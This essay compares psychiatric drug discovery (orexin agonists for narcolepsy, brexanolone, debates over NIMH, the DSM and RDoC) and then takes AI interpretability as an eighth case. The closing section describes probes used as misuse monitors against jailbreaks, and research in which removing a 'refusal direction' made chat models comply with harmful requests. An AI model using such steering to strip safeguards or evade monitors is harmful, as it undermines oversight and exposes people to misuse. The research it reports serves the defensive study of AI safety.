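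In August 1999, *The sleep disorder canine narcolepsy is caused by a mutation* reported that the dogs' faulty gene was the one for the orexin-2 receptor. Within weeks, another team described mice that could not make orexin and had similar sleep problems. Seiji Nishino and colleagues then measured orexin in the spinal fluid of nine patients with narcolepsy and eight controls, and detected it in all the controls but only two of the patients. Postmortem studies in 2000 traced this to the loss of most of the cells that make orexin, while neighbouring cells were intact. *Narcolepsy*, a review of the disease's immunology, says that a healthy brain has only about 70,000 of these cells and that patients lose roughly 90% of them.

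Orexin mutations are extremely rare in people. Most people with narcolepsy carry a particular variant of an immune gene, and many researchers suspect that the immune system destroys the cells that make orexin, but *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Alzahrani and Harbi, 2026) reports that the exact process is still disputed. Studying patients' DNA alone might therefore never have led anyone to orexin.

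### Suvorexant

If orexin keeps people awake, blocking its receptors should help them sleep. In 2007 the Swiss company Actelion reported that its blocker, almorexant, made rats, dogs and people sleepy, but dropped the drug four years later because of side effects. Merck developed another blocker, suvorexant, and the FDA approved it for insomnia in August 2014. That was 16 years after orexin was discovered, only slightly longer than drug development usually takes.

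The benefit is modest. In Merck's phase 3 trials, patients on the lower of two dose levels reported roughly 10 to 20 minutes more sleep a night than patients on placebo. The FDA rejected the higher doses, partly because they could impair driving the next day.

Merck based suvorexant on knowledge of how a healthy brain stays awake, which is easier to establish than the cause of a disorder. Nobody had shown that people with insomnia have too much orexin. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists insomnia, so suvorexant counts as a psychiatric drug with a new mechanism that came directly from basic neuroscience. But the drug does not show that neuroscientists have explained a psychiatric disorder.

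### Replacing the missing signal

A treatment for narcolepsy took much longer. Orexin is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and very little of it would reach the brain from a pill, so chemists needed a small molecule that could activate the receptor in its place. An activator is usually harder to make than a blocker, because it has to change the receptor's shape in the right way as well as bind to it. Yanagisawa and colleagues published the first potent small-molecule activator of the orexin-2 receptor in 2015.

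The Japanese company Takeda tested the idea in patients. Its first drug, danavorexton, had to be given by infusion. According to *Narcolepsy as an immune-associated hypothalamic encephalopathy*, it kept narcoleptic mice and patients awake for up to the maximum time the test allowed. This showed that the receptors could still respond after years without orexin, which had been uncertain.

Takeda then tested a pill, TAK-994, in 73 patients. Those who took it stayed awake 26 to 35 minutes longer than those on placebo, but only 41 patients had results for the primary endpoint, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Takeda stopped the trial in 2021 because the drug was damaging some patients' livers. Alzahrani and Harbi report that liver enzymes rose to a worrying level in five patients, three of whom met the standard criteria for serious drug-induced liver injury.

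Toxicologists found that when the body breaks down TAK-994, some of the products bind permanently to other molecules, which probably caused the liver damage. Researchers had also found no orexin receptors in the human liver. The problem therefore seemed specific to TAK-994, and Takeda could develop a different drug for the same target.

Its next pill was oveporexton. *Oveporexton, an Oral Orexin Receptor 2-Selective Agonist, in Narcolepsy Type 1* reported better wakefulness and no liver damage in a phase 2 trial with 112 patients. The FDA approved oveporexton 28 years after the discovery of orexin. Researchers took only two years to connect orexin with human narcolepsy, but chemists didn't publish a potent activator until about 17 years after the discovery. Making and testing a pill that was safe enough to sell took another 11 years.

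### The oveporexton trials

The FDA based its approval on two 12-week trials, FirstLight and RadiantLight, with 273 participants in total. The primary endpoint was the Maintenance of Wakefulness Test, in which a patient sits in a quiet, dim room and tries to stay awake while scalp electrodes record when sleep begins. At the start of the trials, patients stayed awake for about five minutes on average and typically had more than 20 attacks of cataplexy a week.

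| Trial | Dose, twice a day | Patients on this dose | Extra minutes awake, compared with placebo (95% confidence interval) | Weekly cataplexy rate, as a share of the placebo rate | Stayed awake at least 20 minutes, drug and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstLight | 1 mg | 61 | 13.8 (10.2–17.4) | 34% | 48% and 6% |
| FirstLight | 2 mg | 66 | 17.2 (13.7–20.7) | 38% | 56% and 6% |
| RadiantLight | 2 mg | 70 | 20.1 (16.6–23.6) | 25% | 69% and 0% |

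Cataplexy also became less frequent on placebo, by a median of 28 to 39%, compared with 79 to 89% on oveporexton (Kuntz, 2026, *New Phase 3 Data on Oveporexton for Narcolepsy Type 1*).

The wakefulness results are enormous by psychiatric standards. In RadiantLight, the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.79 minutes. With 70 patients on the drug and 35 on placebo, the standard deviation was therefore about

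$$\frac{1.79}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{70}+\frac{1}{35}}}\approx 8.6 \text{ minutes},$$

which gives an effect size of 20.1/8.6, or about 2.3. The same calculation gives 1.5 and 1.9 for the two doses in FirstLight. Current antidepressants manage only about 0.3. A trial could detect an effect of 2 with half a dozen patients in each group, rather than the 175 or so that an effect of 0.3 requires.

Other drugs of this type work too. *Short‐Term Efficacy and Safety of Oral Selective Orexin‐2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* (Ali, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials of three molecules and found an average gain of 21.9 minutes. The size of the gain varied widely, but every trial favoured the drug.

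Many patients in the oveporexton trials probably guessed what they were taking, because 55 to 60% of those on the drug had insomnia, compared with 1% on placebo, and more than half needed to urinate more often. Guessing could have influenced how they reported cataplexy, but it doesn't explain the wakefulness results well, since patients on placebo in the phase 2 trial did slightly worse on the wakefulness test after eight weeks (Meglio, 2026, *FDA Approves Orexin Agonist Oveporexton for Narcolepsy Type 1*).

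The trials lasted only 12 weeks, so rare or delayed harms could still emerge. Alzahrani and Harbi also point out that nobody has compared oveporexton directly with existing narcolepsy drugs, such as modafinil, and that it replaces a signal without restoring the lost cells. Oveporexton went on sale in the United States in November 2026. Reuters' *Takeda lance un médicament contre les troubles du sommeil aux États-Unis* gives a list price of $16,500 for 60 tablets, or about $200,000 a year before discounts.

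### Why this mechanism led to a drug

Narcolepsy type 1 is an unusually simple problem for drug developers because most patients lack one messenger, orexin, and the receptors for it still work. The disease has a complicated mix of genetic and environmental causes, but they converge on the loss of one small group of cells, so complex causes do not rule out a simple treatment. Schizophrenia is polygenic, and nobody has found a similar point of convergence for it. There may not be one.

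Doctors can also measure the deficit. Patients could qualify for the phase 3 trials with a low orexin level in their spinal fluid or, if they had not had that test, with typical sleep recordings and the immune gene variant. Takeda could thus be fairly sure that its patients lacked what the drug would replace. Johnson & Johnson had no such test for its kappa-blocker trials and had to select patients by their symptoms.

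The animal models were also better. Mice without orexin cells have the same deficit as patients, whereas a rat swimming in cold water is linked to depression only by a behaviour that antidepressants change. The Stanford dogs had broken receptors, so oveporexton could not have helped them, but they showed researchers which signal mattered. The wakefulness test gave a clear result within weeks, which made it practical to try one molecule after another.

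Paul and Potter cite Parkinson's disease as an earlier success of this kind. Postmortem studies found that patients had lost dopamine neurons, and this finding led directly to treatment with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine.

Even narcolepsy may be less simple than this account suggests. In *Human narcolepsy is linked to degeneration of both locus coeruleus and hypocretin neurons*, Thannickal, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the brains of 11 people who had had narcolepsy with cataplexy. Besides the missing orexin cells, they found 46% fewer neurons than controls had in the locus coeruleus, a brainstem region that releases norepinephrine and promotes wakefulness. Narcoleptic mice and dogs had no such loss. The researchers add that 15 to 30% of people with this diagnosis have normal orexin levels.

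Those findings seriously challenge the idea that orexin loss explains every case. However, there were only five control brains. The patients had also died between the ages of 61 and 94, most after decades of illness and often after taking stimulants, so the extra damage could be a late consequence of the disease or its treatment. The trials also show that activating one orexin receptor relieves most of the sleepiness and cataplexy in the patients enrolled, whatever else is wrong in their brains.

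Narcolepsy is a neurological sleep disorder, and both the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2026) and Takeda describe it that way. The FDA calls it "neuropsychiatric" and the DSM-5 includes it, but neither fact makes it closely related to depression or schizophrenia. Oveporexton shows that neuroscience can produce a very effective drug for a brain disorder with a known and simple deficit. It also shows what psychiatry lacks, because no major psychiatric disorder has a known and simple deficit.

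### The hormone theory of postpartum depression

Postpartum depression is plainly psychiatric, and researchers again had a missing molecule in mind. The body converts the hormone progesterone into *allopregnanolone*, which strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger. Allopregnanolone rises during pregnancy and drops sharply after birth. Paul and Potter explain that the brain seems to compensate for the rise by reducing the number of GABA receptors that allopregnanolone acts on, and has to restore them after birth. If this happens too slowly, the mother may have too little inhibition, which could make her anxious and depressed.

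Jamie Maguire and Istvan Mody found this drop in receptors in pregnant mice. They also studied mice that lacked one component of the receptor, the delta subunit. After giving birth, these mice built poor nests, neglected their pups and sometimes killed them. In the original 2008 experiments, Maguire and Mody used THIP, a non-steroid drug that acts on the same receptors. Paul and Potter write that allopregnanolone-like steroids corrected the behaviour, but Maguire and colleagues published a test of a synthetic steroid in such mice only in 2018, when the drug's main human trials were already over.

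The best human evidence came from a 2000 experiment in which Miki Bloch and colleagues gave 16 women hormones to imitate pregnancy and then withdrew them. Five of the eight women with a history of postpartum depression developed significant mood symptoms, and none of the other eight did. This suggests that some women are unusually sensitive to the hormonal change, which would explain why only about one in eight mothers becomes depressed even though all of them go through it. But the experiment also involved oestrogen, so it does not isolate the effect of allopregnanolone, and studies have not consistently found lower allopregnanolone levels in women with postpartum depression.

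### Brexanolone and zuranolone

Sage Therapeutics developed brexanolone, a form of allopregnanolone given by infusion, and was testing it for prolonged epileptic seizures. It also gave the drug to four women with severe postpartum depression in an open-label trial, and all four recovered within days. A placebo-controlled trial with 21 women followed. After 60 hours, scores on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52, had fallen by 21.0 points on brexanolone and 8.8 on placebo.

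The difference was much smaller in the two phase 3 trials, which Samantha Meltzer-Brody and colleagues published in 2018 and which randomised 246 women in total. At the dose that the FDA later approved, scores fell by 17.7 points on the drug and 14.0 on placebo in one trial, and by 14.6 and 12.1 in the other. In the second trial, the placebo group had improved as much as the drug group by day 30. Paul and Potter report that brexanolone rapidly improved symptoms in about 70% of women, but in these trials the average improvement on placebo was about 80% as large as on the drug.

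In March 2019 brexanolone became the first drug the FDA approved specifically for postpartum depression. Few women received it. The infusion took 60 hours in a medical facility, where staff had to watch for sudden loss of consciousness, and the drug alone cost about $34,000. Sage stopped selling it at the end of 2024.

By then Sage and its partner Biogen had zuranolone, a related steroid that women take as a pill for 14 days. In two trials in postpartum depression, it lowered scores on the Hamilton scale by 4.2 and 4.0 points more than placebo did, and the FDA approved it for that use in August 2023. At the same time, the agency refused to approve it for major depression, because the companies had not provided enough evidence that it worked. Its advantage over placebo had been 7.0 points in an early trial with 89 patients, but it was not significant in one later trial and was only 1.7 points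 in another. Supernus Pharmaceuticals bought Sage in 2025 and took over its share of zuranolone, which remained on the market for postpartum depression.

### Was brexanolone designed from its mechanism?

Paul and Potter call brexanolone "successful rational drug discovery". Paul is far from neutral, since he co-founded Sage and helped show in the 1980s that such steroids act on GABA receptors. Still, "chance" is a poor description of the discovery, because Sage used the theory to choose both the molecule and the patients. The four women in the open-label trial recovered as the investigators had hoped, whereas nobody running the Alzheimer's trial of xanomeline had set out to treat psychosis.

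But a trial can succeed even if the theory behind it is wrong. Drugs that strengthen GABA make people sleepy and less anxious, whether or not they have recently given birth. Insomnia alone can add up to six points to a Hamilton score, and anxiety can add further points, so sedation could explain some of the 2.5 to 4.2 point difference. Women who felt drowsy may also have realised they were on the drug.

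Zuranolone provides a partial test of the hormone theory, which predicts a larger benefit in postpartum depression than in major depression. At 50 mg a day, it beat placebo by 4.0 points in postpartum depression and by 1.7 in major depression. This fits the theory, but the patients differed in many other ways and no trial compared the two groups directly. A better test would measure how well each woman's GABA receptors had recovered after birth and check whether women with the slowest recovery benefited most. Doctors have no routine way to measure that recovery, so Sage had to select women by their symptoms and how recently they had given birth.

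## Competing explanations of the gap

Nobody has found a single missing signal that explains depression or schizophrenia the way the loss of orexin explains narcolepsy. Researchers disagree about whether this is the main reason psychiatry has so few new treatments. Some say the field needs more basic science, while others blame its diagnoses, its animal models, its clinical trials or the drug companies. Some critics think NIMH relied too heavily on biology. Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they imply different ways to spend future research money.

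### Too little knowledge of the diseases

Hyman (2023), in *The Biology of Mental Disorders*, blames the gap on the complexity of the human brain, the large differences between individual brains, and the difficulty of getting tissue from living patients. Cancer researchers can remove a tumour and sequence its DNA to find the mutations that make it grow. Companies can then design drugs against the proteins involved. Psychiatrists can't take out a piece of a patient's brain for study, so companies have had to look for compounds that resemble existing drugs. Hyman thinks that large genetic studies, combined with neurobiology, can finally replace this method.

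Paul and Potter also want more basic research. According to the Good Science Project, Potter told the *New York Times* in 2011 that nobody could find breakthrough drugs without first learning far more about the causes of mental illness. He pointed out that scientists still didn't understand how lithium worked.

Narcolepsy is the best case for this view, since the drug followed from finding the cause. The drugs of the 1950s and xanomeline are evidence against it, because doctors saw that these drugs worked without knowing why. Schizophrenia genetics also shows that a field can learn a great deal about a disease without finding a treatment. Supporters can explain any failure by saying that scientists knew too little, so they need to specify which knowledge is missing. In narcolepsy, scientists found a specific deficit that most patients shared and that a drug could still correct in adulthood,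 whereas the hundreds of genetic associations with schizophrenia have not revealed such a deficit.

### Diagnoses that mix different conditions

American psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) to diagnose patients. Its third edition, published in 1980, divided mental illness into 265 diagnoses. Hyman explains that the designers wanted two psychiatrists to give the same patient the same diagnosis, although nobody could yet show that the diagnoses corresponded to separate diseases.

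A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. That allows 227 combinations, and two patients may share only one symptom. The manual also separates conditions that seem related. The Good Science Project cites a study of nearly six million Danish medical records, in which having any one mental disorder raised the risk of every other. Hyman therefore considers the categories both too broad and too narrow.

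If a diagnosis covers several conditions, a good drug can look weak. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size *d*, a trial needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

patients in each group. A drug with an effect size of 0.5 needs 63. If it works that well in only a third of patients and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is about 0.17 and the trial needs about 565.

NIMH created the *Research Domain Criteria* (RDoC) in 2010 to let researchers study mental illness without starting from DSM diagnoses. The framework now has six domains: responses to threat and loss, responses to reward, cognition, social processes, arousal and sleep, and movement. Each domain contains narrower functions, such as how strongly someone responds to a reward. Researchers measure such a function in people ranging from healthy to severely ill, whatever their diagnosis, using several methods, such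 as brain scans, behavioural tasks and questionnaires. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* stresses that RDoC is a research framework, not a diagnostic system, and doctors still use the DSM.

Insel promoted RDoC forcefully. In 2013 he announced that NIMH would move away from DSM categories in its research, remarking that "biology never read that book". In 2014 he announced that it would no longer fund clinical trials that did not investigate a biological mechanism. Psychiatric News reported at the time that he predicted RDoC would transform diagnosis. NIMH's later leaders have been more cautious, describing it as an experimental framework with uncertain prospects, according to Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later*.

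Research did move in the intended direction. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 8,897 grants first funded between 2003 and 2023. The share of projects that spanned several diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. After adjustment for funding and other differences, these projects produced 2.4 more publications each than the rest, but their odds of leading to a patent were 63% lower. Patents are a crude measure of usefulness, since only 2.6% of the grants led to one. The data begin seven years before RDoC, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

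Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2026) report in *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* that, as of March 2026, no approved treatment had been developed explicitly on RDoC principles. The closest attempt was the kappa blocker aticaprant, which researchers first tested in people with anhedonia across several diagnoses. Magaraggia and colleagues suggest that the programme went wrong in phase 3, when Johnson & Johnson returned to patients with a DSM diagnosis of depression and used a general depression score as the primary endpoint. But the main analyses still covered patients with marked anhedonia, and the drug did not clearly relieve that symptom either.

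They also describe ALTO-100, a drug intended to improve learning and memory in depression. Its developer used a biomarker to select patients who seemed likely to benefit, but the drug missed its primary endpoint in that group. This one failure doesn't show that selecting patients by biomarker is a bad idea, because the problem may have been this particular biomarker or the drug itself.

Mixed diagnoses are a problem, but they don't prevent every treatment from working. Xanomeline-trospium helped people with an ordinary diagnosis of schizophrenia, and older antipsychotics relieve psychosis in several disorders. Concern about mixed diagnoses has still influenced plans for the next DSM. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) reports that the redesigned manual would record symptoms that cut across diagnoses and leave room for biomarkers.

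### Animals that cannot show the human symptom

Hyman argues that psychiatrists accepted many animal models because of their *face validity*, meaning that the animals appeared to have features of the human disorder. But the same behaviour can have different causes. *A paradigm shift in translational psychiatry through rodent neuroethology* (Shemesh and Chen, 2023) gives the swimming test for antidepressants as an example. Researchers interpret floating as despair, but an animal that has learned that swimming is futile may be coping sensibly. SSRIs also change the animals' behaviour immediately, whereas patients usually take weeks to improve.

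Even the person running the test can affect the result. Shemesh and Chen cite a study in which ketamine had an antidepressant effect on mice only when a man gave it, because the mice reacted to his scent. According to Hyman, the usual screen for antipsychotics selected drugs for a side effect that patients found distressing, because companies looked for compounds that changed rats' movements as chlorpromazine did.

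Shemesh and Chen would still use rodents, but would keep tagged groups in more natural enclosures and film them for days so that software could track fighting, chasing and avoidance. They recommend studying functions that mice and people share, such as interest in food or company, instead of claiming to reproduce a whole disorder. Measuring a behaviour better would not by itself show whether it has the same cause in a mouse as in a patient.

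Other researchers hope to rely less on animals. In June 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIMH's parent agency, created an office to speed the development of human tissue models and computer simulations (NIMH, 2026). Using human cells avoids the problem of differences between species, but a cluster of neurons in a dish, like an animal, can't show hopelessness.

The drugs' record only partly supports this criticism. Animal experiments encouraged companies to develop the kappa blockers and emraclidine, and these drugs failed. But the kappa blocker aticaprant had also changed reward activity in patients' brains, and emraclidine had relieved psychosis in a small trial, so early human evidence was misleading too. Researchers would need to know what causes depression to build a mouse as useful for studying it as the orexin-deficient mouse was for narcolepsy, so this explanation can't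 be separated from Hyman's complaint about basic knowledge.

### Placebo responses and failure rates

Some useful drugs may have failed because their trials were too noisy. The large placebo responses that Paul and Potter describe make this more plausible. A 2022 analysis by Marc Stone and colleagues covered 232 antidepressant trials submitted to the FDA, with more than 73,000 participants. On average, the drugs beat placebo by only 1.75 points on the Hamilton depression scale. The researchers estimated that about 25% of patients on a drug improved substantially, compared with about 10% on placebo.

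But the placebo response looks large relative to the drug response whenever the drug is weak. For example, two trials of xanomeline-trospium had identical placebo responses, but EMERGENT-3 succeeded and ARISE failed because patients improved less on the drug in ARISE.

Noise could have hidden a useful benefit in BROADEN, the small trial of deep brain stimulation, but probably not in the much larger phase 3 trials of iclepertin and the kappa blockers. Noise may also have led companies to abandon other drugs that deserved a better test.

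Failure rates are also less unusual than many psychiatrists believe. Hyman writes that psychiatric drugs fail more often than any others in late-stage trials. Figures that the trade association BIO published in 2016, covering 2006 to 2015, contradict him:

| Field | Programmes that succeeded in phase 2 | Programmes that succeeded in phase 3 | Programmes entering phase 1 that would reach approval |
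|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | 23.7% | 55.7% | 6.2% |
| Cancer | 24.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| All fields | 30.7% | 58.1% | 9.6% |

Psychiatry did worse than average overall, but not worse than cancer. In BIO's next report, covering 2011 to 2020, the chance of approval was 7.3% in psychiatry and 7.9% across all fields. These figures include new versions of existing drugs, which are more likely to succeed, so they probably understate how often psychiatric drugs with new mechanisms fail. They still suggest that psychiatry's shortage of new drugs comes partly from having few new ideas to test, not just from an unusually high failure rate.

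### The retreat of the drug companies

Companies gave up on psychiatry partly for commercial reasons. Hyman explains that governments and insurers became less willing to pay for expensive new drugs that worked no better than cheap generic ones. At the same time, better science made cancer, autoimmune disease and metabolism more attractive. Harrington (2023), a historian of science at Harvard, adds in *Mental Health's Stalled (Biological) Revolution* that the patents on older drugs were expiring and that companies were struggling with placebo responses.

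On both accounts, the shortage of new ideas came first and drove companies away. Their departure then made the shortage worse, because academic laboratories rarely have the money for a phase 3 trial. This can delay a drug for years. Lilly, for example, licensed xanomeline to Karuna fifteen years after the trial that revealed its effect on psychosis.

Once Karuna and Cerevel had promising results, large companies quickly returned and paid billions of dollars for each of them, but Cerevel's emraclidine still failed. Industry withdrawal can explain why some drugs came late or never got a proper trial, but not why well-funded ones failed.

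Public money has replaced some of the lost investment. ARPA-H, a federal agency for ambitious health research, announced $139 million in April 2026 for 13 teams working on behavioural health treatments, according to NIMH. That is much less than the price of either acquisition.

### Effective treatments that patients do not receive

After writing *Healing*, Insel told the interviewer Lawrence Rubin that the United States had "a crisis of care" and not really a crisis of science. He had concluded that many people with severe mental illness end up homeless or in jail because the care system has no place for them. He said that neuroscientists can't fix that and that NIMH grants aren't meant to.

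Insel's main example was a programme in which nurses visited disadvantaged families at home, which NIMH had supported in the 1980s and 1990s. He thought the research had shown that it worked and that the government should now offer it to millions of families. He also doubted that better health care would be enough, because people's health depends so much on poverty, housing and where they live. He still wanted more money for NIMH and expected its science to bring benefits eventually.

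Coordinated specialty care, which NIMH helped to develop, illustrates his point. It gives young people who have had a first episode of psychosis a team that provides medication, psychotherapy and practical support. In a trial of 404 patients, published in 2015, those at clinics offering this care had a better quality of life and fewer symptoms than those at clinics providing usual care. The treatment required no new drug or brain scan, but many patients still can't get it.

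Brexanolone fits this explanation best, since few women could get the infusion. Poor delivery can't explain why the kappa blockers failed, because the patients in those trials received the drug. Cuijpers estimates that most of the burden of mental illness would remain even with excellent clinics. A crisis of care also doesn't explain why psychiatry has so few new kinds of drug.

### Was biology the wrong emphasis?

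In the 1980s American psychiatry turned away from psychoanalysis and social research and towards the brain. Harrington argues, against the usual history, that there were no new discoveries to force this change. The drugs that psychiatrists were praising dated from the 1950s, and the key research on neurotransmitters was almost as old.

She gives a social explanation instead. Psychoanalytic psychiatrists had lost credibility, and many had blamed mothers for their children's schizophrenia. Families campaigned for the profession to treat schizophrenia as a brain disease, and biological psychiatrists saw a chance to take over. They then had to produce the breakthroughs that the public thought they had already made. Money from drug companies later strengthened the alliance. In 2008, 273 speakers at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting disclosed a total of 888 consulting contracts.

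This history helps explain why biological psychiatrists promised too much, but they could have been right to turn to the brain even if their reasons were poor. The earlier social approach had not worked well either. Harrington says the number of patients in public mental hospitals fell from about 560,000 in 1955 to 160,000 in 1977, while the government built too few community centres to care for those who left. Many ended up in dreary boarding houses, on the streets or in jail. She thinks biological research should continue but share the agenda with other approaches, and she does not want to return to that period.

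Other critics focus on the research NIMH gave up. The Good Science Project reports that around 2016 about 85% of the institute's funding went to basic and translational neuroscience, leaving 15% for services and interventions. The number of clinical trials NIMH funded fell by 45% between its turn to biology and 2017. Torrey and colleagues later found that the number of drug trials for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder it funded outside the institute fell by 95% between 2006 and 2023. A 2013 call for research on eating disorders was for studies of brain circuits and other biological mechanisms, with no mention of family, culture or body image.

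The cut in trials may have been a mistake even if the main goal is new drugs. Funding fewer trials gives researchers fewer chances to make unplanned observations like the one that revealed xanomeline's effect on psychosis. Still, nobody knows how many treatments the money would have produced if NIMH had spent it on trials or social research.

### How long should basic science get?

Joshua Gordon, who succeeded Insel at NIMH in 2016, defended its priorities. In Undark's *Joshua Gordon Wants to Remake Mental Health Care, on a Budget*, he conceded that psychiatry had produced no significant new treatments since the SSRIs and second-generation antipsychotics. He saw this as a reason to spend more on basic science, because researchers didn't know enough to imagine what a transformative treatment would look like. Allen Frances, who had led work on the DSM's fourth edition, replied that 25 years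 of NIMH research had not "helped a single patient".

Frances exaggerated, since coordinated specialty care has helped patients. Gordon had a good argument about timing, because the first orexin drug for narcolepsy arrived 28 years after the discovery of orexin. Hyman likewise believes that large-scale genetics has only recently given psychiatry a reliable starting point. But Gordon named no date or result that would change his mind, and without one, researchers can always ask for more time.

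Getting from a target to a drug usually takes 13 to 15 years, which gives a rough deadline. At that rate, the schizophrenia loci reported in 2014 should lead to a drug between 2027 and 2029, and the rare variants reported in 2022 should lead to one between 2035 and 2037. If these discoveries take as long as orexin did, the dates become 2042 and 2050. The argument that the field needs more time will therefore be much weaker by the middle of the century.

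A better test would count successes. If genetic support helps in psychiatry as much as it does on average across medicine, it would raise an 8% success rate to about 21%. The chance that 20 supported programmes would all fail would then be

$$(1-0.21)^{20}\approx 0.009,$$

or less than 1%. If genetic support makes no difference, the chance is about 19%. Twenty failures in a row would therefore be good evidence against Hyman's optimism, provided that the drugs had different targets and reached them. For the theory about area 25, TRANSCEND will provide an earlier test.

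Budget cuts could make the eventual result harder to interpret. NIMH funded 11% of applications for research project grants in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 21% the year before. If few treatments appear in the 2040s, defenders of basic science will be able to say that the government stopped paying for it.

### The seven cases compared

The last column shows the number of years from the starting point to a treatment's approval or first psychiatric use. If neither has happened, the period runs to the end of the programme or to 2026.

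| Case | Starting point | Did the treatment act on its target? | Did patients benefit? | Years elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatric drugs | Observation of patients | Targets unknown at the time | Yes | About 2 (chlorpromazine, from synthesis) |
| Schizophrenia genetics | 108 loci (2014) | No approved drug has come from them | Not yet | 12 |
| Brain imaging | Average differences between patients and healthy people | Not applicable to a diagnostic test | No routine use in diagnosis | About 35 since the first fMRI studies |
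| Brain stimulation | Scans showing an overactive area 25 | Yes for the region, uncertain for the fibres | Implants: unproven. SAINT: yes, but the scan may not matter | 23 since the first implants; 19 to SAINT |
| Kappa-opioid blockers | Stress experiments in rodents | Yes | No | 14 since NIMH launched its fast-fail programme |
| Xanomeline-trospium | Unplanned finding in an Alzheimer's trial (1997) | Probably, but the receptor that matters is uncertain | Yes, in acute psychosis | 27 |
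| Orexin drugs and brexanolone | Discovery of orexin (1998); hormone experiment (2000) | Probably, judging by their effects | Greatly in narcolepsy, modestly in insomnia and postpartum depression | 28 for oveporexton, 16 for suvorexant, 19 for brexanolone |

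## What interpretability has contributed to AI safety practice

Interpretability is a much younger field than neuroscience, but we can treat it as an eighth case and ask again what researchers found, what they did with it and whether it helped. AI developers also have easy alternatives that psychiatrists lack, such as retraining a model or using a second model to check its output. We therefore also ask whether a simpler method works as well, and whether anyone uses the interpretability method outside research.

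Interpretability's contribution to safety practice has so far varied by method. Google screens for misuse with small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, and Anthropic examines the internals of its Claude models before releasing them. A more ambitious method, meant to split that activity into nameable concepts, has often performed worse than the small classifiers.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

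A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. The model's layers update this list in turn, and then the model predicts the next token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space.

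A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher runs thousands of labelled requests through the model and records the activations *x*. She then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. Take an invented model with two activations instead of thousands. If *x* = (2, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, then *w*·*x* + *b* = 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82, so the probe rates the request as 82% likely to be harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

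A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations. It rebuilds each one by adding together a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers call these directions *features* and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it.

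*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one, to change the model's behaviour. When the Anthropic researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. Steering doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Also in 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction by subtracting chat models' average activations on harmless requests from their average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Steering tests whether information in the activations affects behaviour, whereas a probe, like a brain scan, can only show that the information is present.

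### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those with a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. They had put a lot of work into the method and reasoned that if it was ever going to make models understandable, it should already be useful for some practical task. They expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it should be less likely to rely on quirks of its training data.

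They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new examples. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and handled similar examples, but did clearly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harm.

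The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm, much as some depression classifiers may have recognised the scanner rather than the illness. The researchers fixed the flaw before comparing the methods, which slightly favoured the linear probes. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers report that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare with.

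The autoencoders may be finding the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data in which they knew all the true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Nobody can check whether real activations are easier or harder, because nobody knows a real model's true features. Smith and colleagues are not sure that a real model has a set of true features.

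Smith and colleagues' team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, though they did not call the method useless. By December 2025 the team had largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer models and had adopted an approach it calls "pragmatic". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends testing research on a measurable task and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, probing and steering. It recommends designing new methods only after these have failed. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

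### Probes that screen for misuse

Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and expected developers to find many uses for them as monitors that need little compute. Within a year, Google was using probes to detect misuse of Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research, which focused on requests for help with cyberattacks.

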